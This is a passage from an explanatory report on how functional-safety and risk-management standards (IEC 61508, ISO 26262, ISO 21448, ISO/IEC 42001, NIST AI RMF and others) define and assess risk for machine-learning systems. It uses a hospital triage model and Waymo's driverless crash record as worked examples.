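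A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to succeed the report. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its first part as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series in a joint working group. The project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

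### AMLAS, step by step

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, saw the same gap between AI and conventional good practice. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concluded that developers would have to close this gap with "alternative safety arguments", and offered ten "pillars of assurance" for those arguments, including data, human factors and maintenance. It also warned that following its guidance might not be enough to comply with the law.

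Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York had already developed a six-stage method for writing such arguments. They published it in 2021 as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

| Stage | What the developer does | For the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Takes the safety requirements for the learned component from a hazard analysis of the whole system | Dangerous under-ranking in fewer than 1 in 10,000 visits |
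| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Urgent patients stay in the top ten even if one reading is missing |
| 3. Data | Collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data in three separate sets: for development, internal testing and verification | Each set contains enough young women with heart attacks |
| 4. Learning | Chooses a type of model, trains it and tests it on the internal test data | The vendor records why it rejected a simpler model |
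| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that played no part in its development | 25 dangerous errors in 500,000 past visits |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, checks that earlier assumptions hold and plans for its errors | A monthly audit of what nurses enter, and a rule for missing readings |

At each stage, the developer also fills in a template for part of an argument, and the completed templates together form the assurance case for the learned component. If the verification test fails, the developer goes back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data, and repeats the stages that follow.

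AMLAS addresses the missing specification in stages 2 and 3. The developer cannot specify the right rank for every patient, but can specify the error rate and what the data must contain, and a reviewer can challenge both. AMLAS does not specify how much evidence is enough. It also focuses on models that developers train before use, so a vendor that retrains every quarter must repeat at least the later stages each time.

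Markus Borg and colleagues applied all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023) and published the complete safety case with its software. Their system brakes for pedestrians in a simulator, under deliberately narrow conditions. The project shows that a small team can complete a safety case, but it is much weaker evidence that one could be completed for a system in a real emergency department, where nobody can narrow the conditions like this.

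### A simple monitor around the model

Engineers can also avoid relying on the model for safety. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design in which a complex controller runs the system while it stays within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked controller takes over when the system approaches those limits. The safety argument then depends mainly on the simple controller, which engineers can specify and verify with conventional methods.

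The hospital could add a fixed rule that puts any patient with very low blood pressure or oxygen in the top ten, regardless of the model's ranking. Suppose this rule catches 95% of all patients who need immediate treatment. If its misses were independent of the model's, the five dangerous errors a year would fall to one every four years. But the model may mostly miss patients whose readings look normal, and the rule would miss them too. If the rule catches only two of the five, three errors a year remain.

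The hospital therefore has to measure the rule on the patients the model misses, and it has 25 of them in its records. If the rule would have caught 10 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 21% to 61%. So even with 500,000 visits, the hospital knows the rule's benefit only roughly.

Monitors work best where the system has a safe state. A factory robot can usually stop, though the factory loses some production. An emergency department has no such option, and moving one patient up the queue moves others down. If the rule put one visit in five at the top, the nurses would have 10,000 priority patients a year and would need another way to rank them.

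A person can also act as the monitor, but this can add risk. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who has not noticed black ice may take over from an automated car because it is driving so carefully. A nurse who overrides a correct but surprising ranking makes the same mistake.

Industrial robotics is one field where companies are now trying to combine learned control with conventional safety engineering. Most industrial robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust to variations in material. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an architecture that the German institute developed for Hitachi to safely add AI-based controllers to these robots.

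The railway committee was more cautious. Its 2026 draft leaves the technical requirements for safety functions unchanged and encourages AI mainly in support tools, such as tools that draft test cases or check documents. Retraining is a smaller problem for these tools, but the supplier of a cloud-based tool may still change the model behind it. Under the draft, developers should therefore consider recording the model and data versions and keeping local copies so that they can reproduce old results.

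### The third edition of IEC 61508

Sovrano and Masetti expected European authorities to harmonise or replace IEC 61508 by 2024, but the revision took longer. National committees voted on a full draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), between February and May 2025. The final vote on the third edition of that part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development afterwards. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

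The new edition adopts the technology classes of TR 5469. Under the draft scope published as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the general part of the standard applies on its own to class I software, and with the additional requirements of TS 22440 to class II software. The draft offers no such route for class III software, although engineers can apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. Developers would thus have a recognised way to use a class II model in a safety function, which the 2010 edition did not provide, but they would depend on a specification whose examples were still in draft in 2026.

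The software part also gains requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. For conventional software, engineers can often limit these tests to the parts that a change affects. But retraining can affect every ranking, so the triage vendor would have to repeat all the tests, and would still need new records for any kind of patient that the old tests left out.

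## Automated driving tests the definition of safety, 2016–2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles on American streets without a human driver. Its cars use machine learning to recognise what is around them. Few learning-based systems have such a long public record, so automated driving is a good test of how well a definition of safety based on tolerable risk works for such systems.

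Car makers take their definition of safety from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, which defines it as "absence of unreasonable risk". "Unreasonable" has the same role in this definition as "not tolerable" has in Guide 51's.

### Why trained software fits ISO 26262 badly

ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly than Guide 51 does. It covers only harm from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning that the vehicle fails or departs from its design intent. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severely it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily somebody could still control the vehicle. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and D requires the strictest methods. Koopman and Widen call the controllability rating potentially problematic for a car without a driver, because nobody is on board to take control.

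They also note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks from separate hazards. A car could have 1,000 unrelated hazards, each of which kills someone once every 10 billion miles. Each would look negligible, but together they would kill someone every 10 million miles, about nine times as often as American drivers did in 2013.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) looked for where machine learning does not fit the standard. Like IEC 61508, ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, which a trained model lacks. Nobody could write one for recognising pedestrians, because people learn such categories partly from examples. To allow such software, Salay and colleagues proposed relaxing the requirement for a complete specification and adding partial rules where possible. For example, if the software reports a pedestrian more than nine feet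 tall, it has probably made a mistake.

Salay and colleagues also checked the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. About 40% did not apply to a trained model, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others, such as testing with extreme inputs, still applied because they do not depend on how the software is written. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower integrity levels, so developers had the fewest of them where a failure would be most dangerous. They suggested that the standard should require the aim of a technique, such as software that people can understand, and let developers choose how to achieve it.

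They advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it leaves engineers no stable components to examine. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement. It still described the understanding of how to use machine learning safely as "in its infancy".

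Salay and colleagues also noticed that a driver who trusts the automatic steering may stop watching the road. The driver is then in danger, but there may be no hazard under ISO 26262's definition because the steering has not malfunctioned.

### Harm without any fault

ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", extended the definition to such cases. It keeps "absence of unreasonable risk" but applies it to hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. An insufficiency causes harm only when the car meets a triggering condition. In an example from Koopman and Widen, a car fails to recognise a construction worker dressed in yellow because its training images contained too few people in yellow clothes. The sparse training data caused the insufficiency and the yellow clothes triggered it, without any malfunction.

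Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hazard Management*, extended the idea beyond cars by defining an "AI hazard" as any root cause that stops an AI system from maintaining its intended function. If a program that screens job applications is intended to treat men and women alike, for example, biased training data would be a hazard even if it could not physically injure anyone.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 repeatedly analyze and test their system to find unknown dangerous scenarios, until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. Koopman and Widen doubt that this can always succeed before release, because there may be a very large number of extremely rare hazards. If there are a million kinds of dangerous event, and each kind occurs once in 10 billion miles, a car meets one every 10,000 miles. In 100 million miles of testing, the developer sees about 10,000 events, nearly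 all of different kinds, and fixes the hazard behind each one. That removes about 1% of the kinds, so the car still meets a dangerous event about every 10,100 miles.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to argue that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and it deals mainly with machine learning. Its published scope combines the concerns of the two older standards. It covers systematic errors and random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI parts, as well as "output insufficiencies", where a part with no fault gives an inadequate answer. It also covers AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety. The August 2024 draft had separate chapters on data and on the choice of AI technology, and a passage on setting thresholds for measurements.

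ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a more suitable way to argue for safety but does not change what safety means, so somebody still has to decide which risk is unreasonable. ISO scheduled the document for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

### How many miles would be enough

The record of human drivers is an obvious standard for judging whether the risk of automated driving is unreasonable. In 2016, *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they met that standard. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

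| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million comes from the same formula as the hospital's 30,000 visits. The other two figures are much larger because those tests have to include actual deaths. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths. A car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the 11-billion-mile test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to complete the shortest of the three tests and about 500 years to complete the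 longest. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release.

They pointed out that even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human death rate is known and constant. That rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. The calculation also assumes that the car has one fixed death rate, but developers keep changing the software.

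In other ways the assumptions have proved too pessimistic. Waymo runs nearly 4,000 vehicles instead of the assumed 100, and a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than one of 20%. If a car's death rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are nearly enough for the shortest test, but that test allows no deaths, and its benchmark includes motorways and country roads. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes on their own.

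### What the crash records show

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes its own figures. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with police records in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo.

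| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injury |
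| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims | 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, 90% fewer than drivers of recent models |

The 95% reduction is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If that count was low by chance and 9 was more typical, the reduction would still be about 85%.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count. Companies had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile an hour. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and judged that in 78% of them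 a reasonable person would not have called the police. These judgements were subjective, and each required agreement between at least two of the three researchers.

For injuries, Waymo instead raises the human figure, because police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would fall to about 74%.

The choice of benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo sets the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues set it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which are often dense and dangerous, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. Against their benchmark, Waymo still had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer against its own. When Teoh and colleagues counted crashes of every severity, the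 reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of Waymo's 64 countable crashes involved an empty robotaxi. Having no occupants to injure lowers the number of injuries regardless of how well the software drives, but it cannot explain why Waymo's cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates.

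Critics object that human drivers include people in old cars and people who are drunk or distracted, so a comparison with the average driver shows little about the software. In the insurance study, Waymo did almost as well when compared only with cars built from 2018 to 2021, which partly answers the point about old cars. No comparison has removed the drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

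The combined evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of city street. It is of little use for judging other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough data on the miles it drives. Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate does not show that cars are "safe", and this applies to Waymo's cars too.

### Koopman and Widen: a good average is not enough

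An automated car has a positive risk balance when it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Koopman and Widen observed in 2024 that Waymo and its competitor Cruise both promoted their safety mainly on this basis. Koopman and Widen argue that a car can pass this test and still present an unreasonable risk.

One reason is that the harm may fall on different people. In their hypothetical case, automated cars halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. For a city with 100 road deaths a year, this could look as follows:

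| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 10 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Pedestrians would bear the added danger without getting a ride, and an average would hide the harm to them, as it does for the patients whom the triage model ranks badly. Waymo's record shows no such shift of risk to pedestrians, with 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. But its crash figures leave out harm that happens without a crash. By 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis from various companies got in its way, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. A robotaxi that stops in the road when its software cannot determine how to proceed may avoid a collision but delay an ambulance.

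Koopman and Widen also object that some acts are wrong whatever their effect on total harm. A carmaker had to recall software programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They argue that the public would regard a car that breaks traffic law by design as an unreasonable risk, even if a study showed that rolling through stop signs prevented rear-end collisions. If the car hit a pedestrian it had not detected while doing so, the manufacturer could face a claim for negligent driving.

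Finally, a software defect can cause repeated crashes because every car with the same software has the same weakness. Human errors are less connected, since one driver's failure to notice a parked fire engine does not make other drivers more likely to miss one. NHTSA treats a pattern of repeated failures as a safety defect. Its investigation of one driver-assistance system covered at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, and ended in a recall. According to Koopman and Widen, the agency has not historically asked whether a vehicle does better than human drivers overall.

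Koopman and Widen's most telling case happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but also struck the pedestrian. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. Cruise tried to present this as an event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just hit someone should not move until it has established where that person is. Cruise ended its driverless service the same month.

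Pulling over after a collision is normally a sensible precaution, so one could argue that the robotaxi followed its design intent and that ISO 26262 does not apply. ISO 21448 covers the case more clearly, since the car's ability to keep track of a person was insufficient. A crash rate, however, would hardly reflect the decision to pull over, which horrified the public. Waymo's method, for instance, counts each crash once, by its worst injury. If the first impact had already seriously injured the pedestrian, the count would be the same whether or not the car then dragged the person along.

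Koopman and Widen therefore propose a new definition, under which a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A constraint can be a limit on total risk, a positive risk balance, a limit on the risk to a particular group, or a rule such as stopping at stop signs. Risk would include patterns of loss as well as single losses. They also drop the usual restriction to a defined operating environment, because a car with no driver has to cope by itself when a sudden downpour takes it outside the conditions its developers planned for.

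This definition handles the Cruise crash better than an average does, but its constraints come from "stakeholder requirements", and it does not specify whose requirements count or which should take priority when two conflict. Koopman and Widen present it as the start of a discussion.

### Should fewer deaths decide?

Others think total harm should count for far more. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), published by the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), its head, Jonathan Adkins, complained that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

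Suppose human driving kills 1,000 people a year and automated cars could replace all of it. The cars are now 20% safer than human drivers, and three more years of development would make them 90% safer. Waiting for the safer cars would mean 600 more deaths over those three years. If the early cars never improved, the safer ones would make up for this in less than a year, by saving 700 more lives annually. If the early cars improved just as fast while in use, waiting would have no benefit to offset the 600 deaths. The argument for early release therefore depends heavily on whether a company can and will keep improving cars that are already on the road.

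Both sides can agree about the Cruise crash. Someone who cares only about total harm would also want the company to teach its cars to look for a pedestrian before moving, because this would save lives at little expense. The British test of gross disproportion would require it however well the cars did on average. The two sides disagree about constraints that increase total deaths, as a ban on rolling stops would if rolling stops really did prevent more deaths than they caused. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints might reduce net safety, but they rely on what the law and the public will accept. That is a weak answer to the family of someone who dies in a rear-end collision that the software could have avoided. It is a better answer where the effect on total harm is uncertain, as it still is for deaths.

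Official positions mostly combine the two views. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a positive risk balance along with other restrictions. One restriction, according to Koopman and Widen, is that personal characteristics should not determine who is harmed when a car cannot avoid a crash. They complain that the industry usually picks out only the risk balance.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets two aims for the government's safety principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. A careful driver, who would check where an injured pedestrian was before driving off, is a stricter benchmark than the average driver but harder to measure against. Waymo compares its software in simulations with a model of a sober, attentive driver,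 but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Under UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", so the developer decides what "safe" means and then has to argue that the vehicle meets that definition. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, and it requires developers to track safety indicators after release to find hazards they missed. A company could still define safety as beating the average driver, and a reviewer would have to challenge that definition as well as the evidence. Waymo's stated goal in its own safety case is instead the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo says that its crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

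## ISO 31000 is adapted for AI, 2020–2025

ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk from SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee for artificial intelligence, appeared in February 2023. The committee was writing for every organisation that develops or uses AI, and it started from ISO 31000. Standards for cars and industrial controls start from harm instead.

ISO kept the clause numbers and headings of ISO 31000 and stated under most of them that the older guidance applies. In eight of the twelve parts on the management framework, including those on resources and evaluation, that statement is the entire text. Risk is still defined as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The committee warned in a note that other standards, for example in safety, use the word only for negative outcomes and that this often confuses people, but it did not try to resolve the difference.

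### What the committee added

ISO 31000 has eight principles, and the committee wrote AI guidance for five of them. On involving stakeholders, it notes that they can help identify risks where the people in the data are outliers. For instance, a cardiologist might ask how many young women with heart attacks are in the triage model's records. On using the best available information, the committee warns that past data may be limited because AI has a short history, so developers should keep track of how others use their systems.

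Other additions concern the organisation. The hospital should list all the AI it develops or uses, and name people with the authority to deal with AI risks. It should also consider that staff may lose expertise when AI supports their decisions. Nurses who rarely rank patients themselves may get worse at it, which would weaken any second check on the model.

The most useful addition for safety is about AI that replaces an existing system. ISO suggests comparing the two, including any "risk transfers" from one to the other. Suppose that each patient visits once a year, and that nurses working without the model dangerously under-rank 1 patient in 8,000. Every patient is equally likely to be under-ranked, and one in five of those who are dies. Suppose also that all the deaths the model causes are among the 2,000 patients who are poorly represented in its training records.

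| | Nurses alone | Triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, all patients | 1.25 | 1 |
| Deaths a year among the 2,000 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Yearly risk of death for each of the 2,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Yearly risk of death for everyone else | 1 in 40,000 | almost none |

The model would save one life every four years but make the risk to the 2,000 patients 20 times as high. ISO says only that such a comparison "can be undertaken", so a hospital may omit it.

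Deussen, who edited the standard and works for Microsoft, explained the committee's approach at a workshop in November 2022, during the final ballot. The standard adopts ISO 31000 "entirely" and offers only guidance, with no basis for certification. It covers risks to the organisation, and organisations consider effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks. When identifying risks, for example, an organisation lists what has value to individuals and society as well as to itself.

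So the committee did consider the patients. Their lives belong on the hospital's list, but the hospital evaluates the risk to them against its own criteria and can still use any of ISO 31000's seven treatment options, including insurance and taking more risk.

### The annexes and the triage model

Two annexes list objectives and risk sources that are common in AI. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, lists eleven objectives: accountability, AI expertise, the availability and quality of data, environmental impact, fairness, maintainability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and transparency and explainability. The hospital could match the seven risk sources to these objectives as follows.

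| Risk source | Example in the hospital | Objectives it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | A neighbouring department closes and its older patients arrive | Robustness, safety |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | A nurse cannot tell why the model put a patient last | Transparency, accountability |
| Level of automation | Staff follow the ranking without a second look | Safety, accountability |
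| Machine learning | The records include few young women with heart attacks | Fairness, data quality, safety |
| System hardware | The screen that shows the rankings freezes | Robustness, safety |
| System life cycle | The vendor retrains the model and nobody repeats the tests | Maintainability, safety |
| Technology readiness | No hospital has used such a model for long | AI expertise, safety |

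In 2018 ISO had cut "health and safety" from its examples of objectives in ISO 31000, and the AI committee in effect restored it. But the annexes are informative, meaning they contain no requirements, so a vendor could choose maintainability and security as objectives and leave out safety.

The list of risk sources is a useful prompt but does not replace a hazard analysis. No one reading "complexity of environment" would think of the neighbouring department unless they already had some idea of how its closure could hurt patients.

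A third annex gives an example of how the steps of risk management fit the stages of an AI system's life, from design to disposal. ISO notes that the stages a project covers directly affect its scope and criteria. If the hospital's project covers only the model's use, staff may never examine the training records, because the vendor chose those records at an earlier stage.

### A certificate for the process

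In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, as they do for quality management under ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that issue the certificates.

ISO 42001 shortens ISO 31000's definition of risk to "effect of uncertainty", dropping "on objectives". Deussen's slides attribute this wording to ISO's general rules for management system standards. The standard still requires an organisation to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The organisation must also set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assess the consequences for itself, individuals and societies. Designated managers then approve the treatment plan and accept the residual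 risk.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 reference controls in an annex to 42001, and a company has to justify leaving any of them out. It also notes that 42001 governs an organisation's processes, while the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or the law. Two vendors with the same triage model could therefore both follow the required steps and end up with very different risks to patients.

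| Step in 42001 | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk criteria | No group of patients has a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 | Claims have less than a 1% chance of bankrupting the company in a year |
| Assess consequences | One death a year, among the same 2,000 patients | The same |
| Compare with the criteria | 1 in 2,000, five times the limit | 9%, nine times the limit |
| Treat the risk | Retrain the model on more varied records | Buy insurance |
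| Managers accept the residual risk | At most 1 in 10,000 for the group, if tests confirm it | Almost no risk of bankruptcy; still 1 in 2,000 for the group |

A strict auditor might object that vendor B assessed the consequences for patients but has no criterion for judging them. Vendor B could then add a limit of 1 in 1,000 for patients, which its model already meets. ISO sets no limit that would rule this out, but it requires top management to commit to meeting "applicable requirements". A legal limit on the risk to patients would therefore bind both vendors.

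ISO also lets an organisation choose a different definition of risk. Under a note in 42001, the organisation's role is first to adopt "a vision of risk adapted to its context", and the note gives the definition in Guide 51 as an example. A vendor that adopted the Guide 51 definition could no longer treat the risk with insurance. The note is sensible because a medical vendor and an advertising company face different problems, but it leaves the choice to the organisation, which would find the stricter definition more expensive.

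An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows a hospital that the vendor has a working process. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, because 42001 is not a harmonised standard.

### A second assessment, for people and society

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate "AI system impact assessment" of the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), gives guidance on carrying it out. Deussen was an editor of this standard too.

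The organisation documents the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and where people will use it. It then identifies the people directly affected, the benefits and harms they can reasonably expect, and measures to deal with them. ISO/IEC also provide for formal approval and for thresholds that mark some uses as sensitive or restricted.

The people affected by the triage model include every patient in the waiting room. Its benefits include shorter waits, and its harms include the deaths among the 2,000. A foreseeable misuse might be managers treating the ranking as a reason to employ fewer nurses.

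ISO/IEC describe how the organisation can then incorporate the findings about effects on people "into their overall organizational risk assessment", and under 42001 it "shall consider the results" there. Vendor B would have to write down that its model kills one patient a year and consider this, but it could then insure itself and sell the model unchanged.

The impact assessment therefore partly corrects the organisation-centred definition of risk. A certified vendor can no longer leave patients' deaths out of its analysis because they affect none of its objectives. This helps because managers find it harder to accept a death that a colleague has put in writing, and a court may later read the document. But the assessment gives patients no say in how much risk is acceptable and sets no upper limit on it. The vendor still makes that decision through its original risk process, which runs alongside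 the impact assessment.

Publishing the impact assessment would give it more force, but under 42001 the organisation decides whether to release the results, and to whom. A hospital choosing a triage model would learn more from the vendor's impact assessment than from its certificate, and could make seeing the assessment a condition of purchase.

Researchers have suggested more thorough changes. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) contrasts ISO's focus on organisational objectives with the AI Act's focus on harm to people. The same mismatch led EU officials to judge these standards insufficient. The paper defines risk as a state of uncertainty associated with an AI system that can cause harm. Under this definition, as under Aven and Aven's alternative, risk does not depend on the vendor's objectives.

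*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), on the most capable AI models, takes its structure from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. For content it gives priority to Guide 51, because the main aim is to protect human life. This fits a conjecture in Deussen's slides that approaches to risk management differ in scope and focus but have comparable processes. The conjecture is plausible for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, but it fails for treating them, because somebody has to remove the treatment options that protect only the organisation.

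### NIST leaves the limit open

The US Congress passed an act in 2020 that directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to develop a framework for AI risk. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and applies to all sectors. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

*Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST adapted part of this definition from ISO 31000 and kept the idea that consequences can be positive, but left out ISO 31000's reference to objectives. For negative effects, risk depends on the magnitude and likelihood of harm, which is close to Guide 51's definition. The harm can be to individuals, groups, society or the environment as well as organisations, so a death from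 under-ranking counts as a harm whatever the vendor's aims are.

NIST took its definition of "safe" from another ISO document, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. By this definition, an AI system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The wording is very similar to ISO's 1998 definition of safety in the first version of ISO 15026, and it mentions neither probability nor a tolerable level of risk. Read literally, it makes the triage model unsafe, because the model endangers a patient in 1 visit in 10,000. No emergency department would meet it either. NIST cannot intend this reading, since it warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. A developer could also meet the definition too easily, by defining the conditions to exclude the patients whom the model ranks badly.

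Connecting the definition of "safe" with the definition of risk requires a limit on how much danger is acceptable, and NIST declines to set one. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST describes as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The limit therefore depends on the organisation's objectives, even though NIST left objectives out of its definition of risk. NIST says organisations should follow any limit already set by law or a professional body, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. NIST has also matched its framework with the final draft of 42001, pairing its advice on risk tolerance with the clauses in which an organisation sets its own criteria and treats its risks.

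NIST had good reason not to prescribe a single numerical limit on risk, since one could hardly suit both a triage model and a film recommender. It could still have advised organisations to check the risk to the worst-affected group against a limit, as HSE's approach does. NIST warns that measurements may fail to account for differences between groups, and it admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

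NIST says that if an AI system's risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. ISO 31000 has no comparable passage, and lists stopping an activity only as one option among seven. The triage model causes one death a year, which is a severe harm, so a hospital that took NIST's examples literally would switch it off, even if nurses alone would cause 1.25 deaths a year. To apply NIST's advice sensibly, the hospital needs to compare the model with nurses alone. NIST considers such a human baseline necessary for AI that supports or replaces human work, but difficult to establish systematically.

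In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the 2023 framework. The revision may affect what NIST says about unequal effects on groups, but the instructions do not concern the definition of risk or the passage on tolerance. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, and no new version seems to have appeared since. NIST has also been adding advice for particular uses. Its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026.

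### Does adoption reduce harm?

No published study seems to have examined whether organisations that adopt ISO/IEC 23894, 42001, 42005 or the NIST framework go on to cause less harm. According to research cited in *CORTEX* (2025), adopting 42001 can improve an organisation's practices in ethical AI governance. Better practices may well prevent harm, but a company can also improve its paperwork without changing its model, as the Nimrod safety case showed.

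In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons (2026) came closer to observing the NIST framework in use, but used language models to play the staff. The study combined four roles at a consumer lender with two AI systems and three difficult cases, and scored 120 responses. The simulated staff generally understood their roles and turned the framework into local activity, but whether that activity amounted to real governance depended strongly on the role. The framework also suited a model that only decided on loans better than a large language model assistant embedded in the staff's work. These results are a reason to look for the same problems in real companies, but the simulated staff had no careers or budgets to protect, and the study involved no borrowers.

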